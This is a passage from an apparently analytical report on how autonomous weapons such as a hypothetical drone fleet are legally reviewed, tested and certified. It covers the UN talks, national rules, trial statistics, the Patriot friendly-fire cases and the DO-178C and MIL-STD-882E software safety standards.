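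NATO's targeting procedure is similar. Staff list candidate targets, check the intelligence and review whether each target is lawful. After approval, the crew must still positively identify the target before attacking it. In the invented fleet, the commander and the lawyers can decide at 11:30 that a class of vehicle is a lawful target, but only the drone can determine at 11:52 whether the object in front of it belongs to that class.

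If Sari is right, the recognition software carries out part of a legal duty, and its error rate becomes evidence of whether the attacker took feasible precautions. In the Red Cross's view, searching for a class of targets is lawful only where the commander can be confident in advance about everything the drone might mistake for a target. Both views require reliable error rates for the intended area. The Red Cross's view also requires good intelligence about who and what is there, which becomes less accurate as time passes after launch. Sari cites a 2021 study by Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac that leaves open how long an assessment made before launch stays valid.

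On July 6, 2026, about six Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia without a radio link to their operators, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, which draws on a New York Times investigation. One drone's software chose its target, most likely propane tanks it had been trained to recognize. The drone missed, hit an apartment building and killed three people. A more accurate drone would have spared the building, but recognizing a propane tank doesn't establish that it is a military objective. That depends on what the tank is used for, which a camera usually can't show.

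### What would show that a weapon is predictable

Since 2021, the ICRC has asked states to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest. The first kind is unpredictable weapons, whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The second is weapons that target people. For the rest, the ICRC wants limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and human supervisors who can switch the weapon off.

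The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes restricting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. These objects are military however they are being used, whereas a civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers and stop being one when they get off, possibly before the drone arrives. The restriction would make the evidence much easier to produce, because it would only have to show that the drone can recognize a kind of object, not that it can determine how people are using the object. It would also have ruled out the propane tanks as targets.

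The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to apply, because "predictable" can mean at least two things. Most recognition software is predictable in the narrow sense that the same image always produces the same answer. This is of little use to a commander, because a drone will never see exactly the same image twice. A commander needs to predict how often the drones will attack the wrong thing in a given place, and which conditions raise that rate.

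The developer could show this by committing to a forecast before independent trials, for example that the drones will attack no more than one in 1,000 civilian vehicles in open country by daylight, and no more than one in 200 in rain. The testers would then choose conditions that the developer hadn't seen. Results that matched the forecast across many conditions, including decoys and jamming, would be good evidence of predictability within those conditions. A low error rate on its own would be weaker evidence, because the developer might have been lucky in the choice of trials.

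Predictability is also different from safety. A drone that reliably attacks one civilian vehicle in ten is predictable, and using it near civilians would be unlawful because those attacks are foreseeable. Limits on area and duration make a drone's behavior easier to forecast by narrowing the range of conditions it may meet. But a forecast for one drone isn't enough for a fleet of 10,000, because many drones could fail from a common cause.

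### The UN text and the November conference

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts or bans weapons considered indiscriminate or excessively injurious. Its 128 member states decide by consensus. On September 4, 2026, their group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons adopted a non-binding set of elements for a future instrument.

According to the ICRC paper, the July draft required testing in realistic and variable operational environments, and it required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. It also prohibited the use of weapons whose effects in an attack can't be anticipated and limited as the law requires.

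The adopted version is weaker. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, or the design and development of weapons. The organization campaigns for a treaty and blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. Austria also complained at a preparatory meeting the following week that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

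The group's chair summarized the adopted text at that meeting, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript. He said it contains measures to reduce risks at various stages of a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. This requirement is probably easier to satisfy than a requirement of reliability, because a commander may understand that a drone makes more mistakes in fog even if no one has measured how many.

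The group's earlier conclusions cover testing, legal reviews and limits on area and duration, which the chair's summary doesn't discuss. The group's 2019 principles repeat the duty to review new weapons and call for risk assessments during testing. Its 2023 report calls on states to limit, when necessary, the targets, duration, geographical scope and scale of a weapon's operation. Neither document gives a figure for any of these limits.

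The new definition could matter more to reviewers. It covers combinations of weapons and technological components that are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results and without an operator's intervention. Sari warns in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this could extend Article 36 reviews to sensors and data systems merely because they can feed data to an autonomous weapon. If a network uses different sensors to find the target each time, it may be impossible to say in advance what the reviewer should examine.

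A change to the operating manual can make the invented fleet's drones semi-autonomous under the US directive. They could remain autonomous weapons under the UN definition, however, because it uses the word "capable" and the hardware would still be capable of finding and attacking targets without an operator.

The convention's review conference ended early on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. It gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that the text's references to control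 and human judgment create no new legal standards. If states do agree on binding rules, they will also need a way to verify compliance, and cryptographic proofs are one candidate. For now, Article 36 remains the main treaty rule requiring states to examine a new weapon before using it.

### Britain, NATO and Ukraine

Britain has published more detailed rules for military AI than most states. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, applies to AI across the department, from office software to weapons. It covers governance, development and assurance throughout a system's life. It is meant to put five principles from 2022 into practice: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. Senior officers for responsible AI oversee compliance in each part of the department, and riskier projects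 need approval at a higher level.

JSP 936 supplements the legal review and the ordinary safety rules. British defense safety rules already require a safety case, a form of assurance case that covers a stated use in a stated environment. A safety case makes gaps easier to find, because a reviewer can ask which piece of evidence supports which claim. It can still be wrong, especially if the developer describes the environment too optimistically. The US directive gives senior officials a checklist but doesn't require the developer to connect the evidence into one argument, as a safety case does. Neither JSP 936 nor the US directive sets a general maximum error rate for weapons.

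NATO adopted principles for military AI in 2021. Under the reliability principle, each system should have explicit, well-defined uses, and its safety, security and robustness should be tested and assured within those uses throughout its life. The principle relies on existing NATO or national certification procedures. It ties evidence to a stated use, as a legal review does, but member states decide how much evidence is enough.

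Ukraine has published a more concrete requirement. Hindustan Times describes defense ministry tests in September 2026 in which each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armored vehicle from at least 500 meters away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. The test set a clear standard for hitting the right vehicle but, as described, didn't measure how often a drone would lock on to the wrong one. That omission matters less when, as is usual, an operator picks the target and the software takes over only for the final seconds.

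### What Russia and China have made public

At the September meeting, Russia's delegation said that existing international law fully applies to weapons with AI and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It called human control important but wanted each state to choose the form. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, but gave no test standard for showing whether a particular weapon does.

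China's brief statement welcomed the experts' report and asked for a next mandate that everyone could accept. In a 2018 working paper for the talks, China listed features of lethal autonomous weapons, including no human intervention throughout the mission and no way to terminate it. A drone with a working off switch doesn't fit that description, even if it often attacks the wrong vehicle.

Neither country appears to have published a counterpart to the US directive or JSP 936 that names the approving officials and the evidence they need. Both may have demanding internal rules, and Russia has long put major weapons through state trials before accepting them into service. The drones at Zaporizhzhia show that Russia uses weapons that choose their own targets, but they don't show what tests those weapons had to pass first.

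## What testing can and cannot show

The officials and lawyers who review a weapon rely mainly on test results. Engineers run developmental tests while building the weapon, usually under controlled conditions, to find faults and compare the design with its specification. For the hypothetical fleet of 10,000 drones, they might fly a drone past a parked truck from every side or let its battery voltage drop in mid-flight. In operational tests, ordinary troops use a nearly finished weapon in conditions meant to resemble war, while testers judge whether it does its job. In these tests, troops in a hurry may launch drones in ways that no engineer thought of.

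Simulation can be a digital battle, or a bench setup in which the drone's real computer receives artificial camera images. In red-team trials, testers play the enemy and try to make the weapon fail, for example by parking decoys, draping nets over vehicles or sending false navigation signals. A red team that fools the drone has shown that a weakness exists, but not how often the drone will fail in use, because the team went looking for failures. Measuring that rate takes many trials that resemble real missions.

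### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose a sortie counts as a failure if it ends in an unintended engagement, and call the probability of this p. A sortie then goes well with probability 1 − p, and n independent sorties all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The testers want a clean run so long that a weapon with failure rate p would rarely produce one. If "rarely" means with a probability of at most α, they need

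(1 − p)^n ≤ α.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and therefore reverses the inequality, gives the zero-failure bound:

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p).

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and n is about 3 divided by p. The last column of the table assumes that every trial uses up a $3,000 drone.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure | Expected failures in 10,000 sorties at that rate | Cost of the drones |
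|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 100 | $0.9 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10 | $9 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1 | $90 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 0.1 | $899 million |

The whole fleet would cost about $30 million. If each test destroyed a drone, ruling out an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would take three times as many drones as the military wants to buy. In practice, testers can break off most attacks before impact and fly the same drone again, but they would still have to pay for staff, test ranges and target vehicles, and check what each drone was about to hit.

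If the drone's timer works on all 200 of the test flights imagined earlier, the testers can rule out only failure rates above about 1.5%. A 1.5% rate would mean 150 failures across the fleet.

"95% confidence" means that a design with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass the test at most one time in 20. It does not mean that a particular weapon that passes has a 95% chance of being better than that. Good designs can also fail the test. A drone with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, would have about a 26% chance of at least one failure in 2,995 sorties. The testers could allow for this by accepting one failure, but they would then need roughly 4,700 sorties to support the same claim. If engineers repair the fault instead, the count strictly has to start again, because the repaired software is a different program.

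### Ten failures or ten thousand

The calculation assumes that sorties fail independently. If they do, the fleet would be expected to cause ten unintended engagements at a rate of 1 in 1,000, and the actual number would very probably be between 3 and 20. A commander can plan for a number in that range, though it may be unacceptable.

Now suppose that the drones never fail individually, but that there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of a condition that makes all of them fail together, such as fresh snow, an error in a map update or a new paint scheme on civilian trucks. The expected number of failures is again ten. But 999 times out of 1,000 there are no failures, and the other time there are 10,000 unintended engagements. An average failure rate doesn't distinguish these two fleets.

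Ordinary trials don't distinguish them well either. If testers fly 2,995 sorties without a failure over 30 days at one desert range, they have nearly 3,000 trials of whatever varies from flight to flight, but only 30 of whatever varies from day to day and one of the landscape. For faults that depend on the day, the same formula rules out only rates above about 9.5%.

The Patriot air-defense system had a fault of this kind in the 1991 Gulf War. The Register (2004) reproduces a government report on the battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, which failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 Americans. A software problem made the battery's tracking less accurate the longer it ran. Flying more targets past a freshly started battery wouldn't have revealed the fault. Because the fault was in the software, other batteries that ran the same software for as long would have had it too.

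A military could split its fleet between two programs from separate developers, hoping they wouldn't fail together. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite experiments in which this kind of diversity improved reliability, but much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. Developers tend to make similar mistakes, and some inputs, such as an image of a half-buried tank in fog, are hard for both programs. Launching in smaller waves would probably help more, provided someone notices the failures in one wave before launching the next.

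### Failure rates too low to test

Two papers from 1993, the Littlewood and Strigini paper and one by Butler and Finelli of NASA, make the classic argument that testing can't establish very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours on average before it failed. Seeing one failure would take over a million years of testing with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. A single failure would still be too little data for a reliable estimate.

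According to Littlewood and Strigini, if an observer starts with no information about a system and sees it run for t₀ hours without failure, the chance that it runs another t hours without failure is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%. For a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer must first see the system run for a billion hours without failure.

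Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because testers run into the frequent faults first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini give data from the testing of a command-and-control system, in which the estimated time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 units between the 40th and the 130th failure. That less than fourfold improvement took almost twelve times as much total testing. They also cite a study of large programs in which about a third of the faults each appeared only once in roughly 5,000 years of operation.

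These requirements come from aircraft, and nobody expects a $3,000 drone to be as reliable as an airliner. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because the sophisticated technology that protects against the enemy conflicts with the simple, conservative design that protects against the system's own faults. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 per sortie is well within what testing can establish.

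The argument becomes relevant again when the requirement applies to the whole fleet. The aircraft figure also has to be judged across a fleet, where one failure in a billion hours still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Suppose a government wants a 95% chance that 10,000 drone sorties produce no unintended engagement. Each sortie may fail with a probability of no more than about 5 in a million, and showing this takes some 584,000 clean trials. If the testers stop after 2,995 clean trials, Littlewood and Strigini's formula, applied to sorties instead of hours, gives a 23% chance that the next 10,000 sorties will all be clean.

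### Ways to get by with fewer trials

One reply is that everyone starts with some information. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Developers of a drone could similarly use evidence from earlier models, run simulations or field the weapon in stages.

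Trials of earlier models can count as evidence if the models are similar enough. If reviewers counted 2,000 clean trials of the new drone's predecessor, the drone would need only 995 more to reach 2,995. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that no convincing measure of similarity between two programs exists, so reviewers have to judge how many trials to count. The developer's record is even weaker evidence. If a method has worked on all of ten earlier products, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that it works on the next one at 11 in 12. When the reliability requirement is extreme, nearly all the confidence has to come from evidence gathered before the test. After only 1,000 hours of testing, reviewers can believe in a median time to failure of a million hours only if they believed in it almost as firmly beforehand.

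Simulation makes it practical to run large numbers of tests. If a computer simulates one sortie per minute, it can finish 29,956 in three weeks, and 1,000 computers can finish them in half an hour. Butler and Finelli accept that accelerated testing can establish even extreme reliability for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be run very fast. They exclude real-time systems such as flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs every second and usually need most of their computing power to keep up. They also point out that someone has to determine whether each answer was right. Checking is easy for the drone's timer and for simulated vehicles, which come with labels, but slow for real camera footage.

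The bigger problem is that the simulator may not represent the conditions in which the drone fails. If it doesn't model snow, even a billion simulated sorties provide no evidence about how the drone performs in snow. Real flights have to test whatever the simulator leaves out, and the zero-failure bound applies in full to those flights.

Staged fielding avoids this difficulty because the trials take place in the war. A military might send out 100 drones, then 1,000, then all 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini's formula is a reason to expand in smaller steps. After 100 clean sorties, someone with no other information should put the chance that the next 900 are also clean at only 10%. If each stage instead doubles the total, the chance that the next stage is clean is 50%. The people near the targets also bear the risk of these trials, which is a serious objection if laboratory work could have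 found the same fault.

Deploying in stages is useful only if the military finds out about failures. Nobody watches the hypothetical drones after launch, and a drone that has crashed into a tractor can't send back a picture of what it hit. The military would need recorded images, flights over the area afterwards and a place to collect the results. The Senate committee's draft defense act would create a repository for system failures, unintended behavior and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association.

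For a requirement of about 1 in 1,000, combining these methods can plausibly replace many live trials. It gives much less assurance against a rare condition that affects the whole fleet, because that condition may never have arisen with the earlier models, in the simulator or with the first 100 drones.

### Why trials may not resemble war

Test results carry over to operations only if the trials are a fair sample of operations. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability can be stated only for a particular environment, and that when they wrote there was no known way to convert a result from one environment to another.

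The formula treats p as a fixed number, but in war an opponent changes the environment on purpose. If the drones mistake a certain arrangement of tarpaulin and pipes for a rocket launcher, and the enemy finds out, he can put that arrangement wherever he likes. A mistake that occurred once in 10,000 trials could then happen on most sorties. Hall, an analyst on the Joint Staff, wrote in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (2017) that operators were finding it increasingly difficult to predict how a system would perform against an adaptive adversary. He called for more simulation and experiments as well as rigorous testing. These can prepare a weapon for tricks that the testers think of, and a good red team will think of many.

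In Rolling Stone's *Das Militär setzt verstärkt auf KI. Das gefährdet Zivilisten*, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, says that AI-guided drones in Ukraine didn't work as promised and that Russian jamming of satellite navigation could disrupt them. Jamming is a familiar threat, so his point is that the developers should have found the problem in testing rather than on the battlefield.

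Simulator results can be misleading. Recognition software may do well on computer-generated vehicles because the generator draws their edges too cleanly, or it may do badly for a reason that doesn't exist outdoors. Testers can check by flying some missions both for real and in the simulator. If the results match, that validates the simulator only for the conditions they flew in. Testers have the fewest real flights for comparison in rare and dangerous conditions, where simulation would save the most effort.

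Another problem is that groups of weapons can have too many joint states to test. Ten drones that can each be in ten states, such as searching, attacking or returning, have ten billion (10^10) joint states. Testing them all at one per second would take 317 years. For 10,000 drones, the number of joint states is a 1 followed by 10,000 zeros.

The figure somewhat overstates the difficulty. If the ten drones are interchangeable, only the number in each state matters, which leaves 92,378 combinations. In a swarm, however, the drones' positions and the order of their messages usually matter, so the drones are not interchangeable. Nobody tests every state of a single drone either. The zero-failure bound doesn't depend on the number of states, as long as the trials are a fair sample of real missions.

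Each trial of a swarm has to involve the whole group, because interaction between its members can produce emergent behavior that none of them shows alone. Suppose each drone shares its sightings, and the others treat a shared sighting as partial confirmation. If one drone misidentifies a tractor as a target, the next needs less evidence to make the same mistake, and the error soon spreads through the group. Each drone might still pass every individual test. Running 2,995 missions would take 29,950 drone flights for a swarm of ten and 299,500 for a swarm of 100.

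The drones in the hypothetical example don't communicate, so they can't fail in this way, which is a good reason not to add communication. They can still affect one another. For example, smoke from one drone's strike may hide the markings on an ambulance from the next drone.

### What testing had shown about Patriot

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. Unlike the hypothetical autonomous drones, Patriot has human operators, who could have stopped both launches. But the software handled most of each engagement, and the public record of the official inquiries is unusually detailed, so the case shows what tests of an automated weapon can miss and what can happen to the problems they find.

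On March 22, 2003, a Patriot battery tracked a Royal Air Force Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait. The system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew fired in self-defense. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered many types of missile from around the world, and the Tornado's descent fitted them. The aircraft's identification transponder, which answers a coded radio signal to show that an aircraft is friendly, had a fault that the cockpit didn't display. The battery could have tried a simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew saw little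 of the wider air picture.

The British board thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited. The board said the crew had about a minute to decide, but a later Army study gives less than ten seconds. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The US investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004), so the procedures themselves were part of the problem.

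In April 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. Operators at two batteries and a command center all made the same mistake, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Three separate posts would be a strong safeguard if their errors were independent, but in this case they were not.

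This record looks much worse per engagement than per flight. The Army study *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley 2007) lists 11 engagements by US Patriot units, two of which hit friendly aircraft. The Army considered that 18% rate unacceptable. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft per 20,000 flights, which is better than 1 in 10,000. To rule out a rate of 1 in 20,000, testers would have needed more than 60,000 flights without a friendly aircraft being shot down.

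The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, noted that with about 60 Patriot units deployed, the system may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even very unlikely failures could lead to deaths. The board also found that Patriot's largely automatic mode suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile the system engaged.

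Testing had revealed Patriot's basic fault. Hawley reports that in a series of operational tests, the system sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. It had also targeted friendly aircraft in an evaluation in March 2000 and an exercise in April 2002, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. The transponder system had performed poorly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that this had never led to a proper repair. Software upgrades didn't fully fix the misclassification, and the operators' training didn't cover it.

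The Army assumed that operators would catch the software's mistakes, but Hawley found that no test had ever checked this. Operators were also poorly prepared to do it. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training had focused mainly on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills needed to track other aircraft had declined. Hawley specializes in human performance, so his emphasis on operators is unsurprising, but the Defense Science Board also recommended giving them more control.

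The U.S. Army said in December 2004 that changes to hardware, software and tactics had already improved Patriot. In a later operational test of software meant to correct the problems from Iraq, Hawley's team still saw simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, far too often. He writes that the request to release the software nevertheless mostly left out the problems with operators and training. The full Army and Defense Science Board reports are classified, so outsiders can't check how serious the remaining faults were.

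The invented fleet's designers can't assume that an operator will catch mistakes, because there is no operator. More tests won't help if nobody has to act on the results. If tests show that the drones misclassify tractors, the officials must have the software fixed, restrict where the drones may fly, or accept the error rate.

### Fewer people to check the tests

In the United States, the director of operational test and evaluation is meant to insist on such results. The services run most of the tests themselves, and the director's office approves their plans and independently assesses the results. Congress created the office in 1983 after embarrassing weapons failures, including the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun and deadly malfunctions of the M16 rifle, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* by POGO, a group that monitors government waste.

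In late May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by more than half. His reasons appear in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. He wrote that the office performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" and that an internal review had found it to be an obstacle to getting the best systems to the troops quickly. Former senior defense officials told the magazine that the cut could speed up fielding but risked the loss of independent oversight. Hegseth's complaint has some merit, since a delay also costs lives if troops are waiting for a weapon that works, but his order doesn't show that the office caused much delay.

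Between January and June 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audited the results of the testing office's reorganization. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the reorganization streamlined some processes but reduced the testing office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. Legis1's summary of the audit adds that a work stoppage on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. POGO reports that the testing office removed 99 programs from its oversight list.

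The Pentagon proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal 2027, according to the Arms Control Association. If Congress approved the cut and also passed the Coons–Reed testing duty, which is in the Senate committee's draft, the director would have to do much more work with a third of the budget.

In December 2024, about five months before the cuts, the Pentagon issued a manual on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. But specialists still have to judge whether a test plan includes enough landscapes, whether a simulator is valid for snow, and whether 2,995 flights at one range count as 2,995 trials. The audit found that the office already lacked expertise for some of the programs it oversees. The invented fleet, at about $30 million, would also be a very small program by Pentagon standards, and a short-staffed office might well leave its testing to the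 service that wants to buy it.

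## Certification of safety-critical software, and what happens when it changes

Testing can't demonstrate the failure rates required of civil aviation's most critical functions, around one failure per billion flight hours. Regulators therefore certify software mainly by examining how its developers specified, wrote and checked it. The usual standard is DO-178C, which the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE released around the start of 2012. American and European regulators accept it as a way to show that software is airworthy, though it isn't a law.

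### From the severity of a failure to the evidence

Engineers first work out what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed. The worst effect sets the software's level, from A to E, which determines how much evidence the developer must produce. The failure rates and objectives in this table come from Rapita Systems, which sells tools for this work.

| Level | Effect of a failure | Permitted rate per flight hour | Objectives | Code that tests must exercise |
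|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 71 | Every condition in every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | Higher than for level C | 26 | No minimum |
| E | None | No limit | 0 | No minimum |

The rates apply to the aircraft's functions, and developers don't have to show that the program itself meets them. Instead, they have to meet the objectives, for example by showing that tests cover every requirement. At level A, close to half of the objectives also require independence, meaning that someone other than the author does the checking.

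Traceability links each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. For the invented fleet of 10,000 drones, the rule against starting an attack more than 30 minutes after launch might be linked to a more detailed requirement that the timer must keep its count through a restart, then to particular lines of code and their tests. An inspector can also start from any line of code and look for the requirement it serves. If a programmer left in a bench-test routine that sets off the weapon without checking the timer, no requirement would call for it, and the developer would have to remove or justify it.

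Structural coverage is another way to find such code. As Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* explains, developers run the tests they wrote from the requirements and record which parts of the program ran. If some code never ran, that suggests a test or requirement is missing, or that the code shouldn't be there.

The strictest measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), applies at level A. Suppose the drone may attack only if it is inside the area, within its 30 minutes and looking at a recognized target. These three conditions can combine in eight ways, and MC/DC requires tests of four: one with all three conditions true, and three in which a single false condition prevents the attack. Now suppose a programmer typed "or" instead of "and", so that a drone inside the area attacks if it is either within its time or looking at a target.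 At level B, two tests could be enough, one with every condition true and one with the drone outside the area, and the faulty program would pass both. It would fail the MC/DC test in which the 30 minutes have run out. NASA requires full MC/DC for its own safety-critical software.

All of this checks code against requirements, so a timer with the wrong time limit in its specification could still pass at level A.

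DO-178C also doesn't explain why meeting its 71 objectives should make anyone confident that an aircraft is safe to fly in. NASA's Explicate '78 project tried to write out the missing argument as an assurance case. Its report, published by the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes the standard's justification as implicit. The best support for the approach may be the industry's safety record, but that record comes from aircraft whose designs change slowly and whose operators report accidents.

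### Proof in place of some tests

A supplement called DO-333 lets developers meet some of the objectives by formal verification. If a proof shows that the drone's timer code meets a detailed requirement, the developer may be able to omit the tests for that requirement.

A developer who uses proof in place of tests must use a sound method, meaning one that never reports a false property as proven. The developer must also justify the assumptions, show that the model represents the real software, and show that the proof tool is trustworthy enough for the job. Leaving out tests removes the usual way of measuring coverage, so the developer needs other evidence that the requirements are complete and the program does nothing unintended.

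Some tests on the hardware remain necessary, because a proof about source code doesn't establish that the compiled program works on the drone's processor with its real clock. Proof can still replace enough testing to be worthwhile. Before DO-333 existed, Airbus replaced tests of individual routines with proofs for some of the A380's software. The DO-333 supplement makes proof an option, but DO-178C doesn't require it at any level.

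### "Release weapon" under the military standard

The US Department of Defense has its own safety standard, *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. Directive 3000.09 refers to it in its general policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, according to DeLuca and Vega's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (2024). The standard is therefore also relevant to weapons exempt from the senior review.

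The standard starts from hazards. Engineers would call the function that commits the imaginary drone to an attack "release weapon". The hazard is that the software releases the weapon at the wrong object, outside the area, or on the ground next to the launch crew.

Engineers first grade the severity of the possible accident. This one could kill someone, and a single death is enough to make it "catastrophic", the highest of four categories. One drone killing a tractor driver therefore gets the same grade as a common-cause failure that sends all 10,000 drones into civilian traffic.

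For most hazards, the next step is to estimate a probability and look up the risk in a matrix. A catastrophic hazard is a High risk if it is likely to occur at some point in the life of a single item, and a Serious risk if it is "remote". If it is "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million, the risk is Medium, the lowest rating a catastrophic hazard can receive. If each drone flies once and one sortie in 10,000 goes wrong, the hazard would probably count as remote and the risk as Serious. To lower the risk to Medium on test results alone, the developer would need about three million trials without a failure.

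Software is assessed differently from hardware because developers can't estimate the failure rate of a single software function from historical data, as they would for a pump. Instead, they combine severity with the degree of control the software has over the hardware to assign a criticality index from 1 (the most demanding) to 5.

| Who or what can prevent a wrong release | Control category | Index if a mistake could kill |
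|---|---|---|
| Nobody, once the software decides | 1 | 1 |
| An independent safety mechanism, or an operator who has time to act | 2 | 1 |
| A person must complete the command, and there are redundant independent safeguards | 3 | 2 |
| The software only supplies information for an operator's decision | 4 | 3 |

The fleet's release function is in category 1, so its index is 1. The developer must analyze the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth tests specifically for safety. At index 2, the developer does not have to analyze the code.

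The Department of Defense safety standard calls its first two control categories "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous", but they don't match the directive's terms. The semi-autonomous version of the fleet is exempt from the directive's senior review, but its release function is still in the standard's category 1 because nobody can intervene after launch. Adding an operator with enough time to stop an attack would move the function to category 2, but its index would stay the same, so the standard is harder to get around than the directive in this respect.

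MIL-STD-882E is also much less detailed than DO-178C. It describes the level of rigor for index 1 in one sentence, and developers have to look up the details in separate guidance such as the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018). *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) says the military standard offers little guidance on which safeguards suit which level of risk, and suggests borrowing from the car industry's safety standard.

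The standard ranks types of safeguard, with eliminating the hazard by design first and training and written procedures last. For hazards that could kill, programs should avoid relying on procedures alone. This is a problem for the semi-autonomous version of the fleet, which relies on the operating manual alone to keep the drones to a selected formation.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

A program can skip the required software tasks, but for an index 1 function the risk then counts as High. The program manager must either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal risk assessment so that someone can accept that risk.

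MIL-STD-882E refers to the Pentagon's acquisition rules for who must accept each risk. The engineering part of those rules moved into the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020). Under the long-standing division of responsibility, the service's top acquisition official accepts High risks, a program executive officer (who oversees a group of programs) accepts Serious ones, and the program manager accepts the rest. A user representative must agree before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk, but nobody has a similar role on behalf of civilians near the target.

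These officials may accept any level of risk, because the standard defines acceptable risk as whatever the responsible authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. The definition is circular, but it at least produces a record of who accepted which risks for which version of the weapon.

MIL-STD-882E doesn't appear to have a successor yet. Since a September 2023 revision known as Change 1, programs must identify requirements for reducing civilian harm, write them into the specification and pass them on to subcontractors. DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) describes a review that found 62 gaps in the standard and could lead to a version F, if the Pentagon keeps the standard. In 2026, GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) still listed Change 1 as the current version, and a May 1 supplement from the Department of the Air Force (2026) still referred to MIL-STD-882E.

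### Why learned software fits badly

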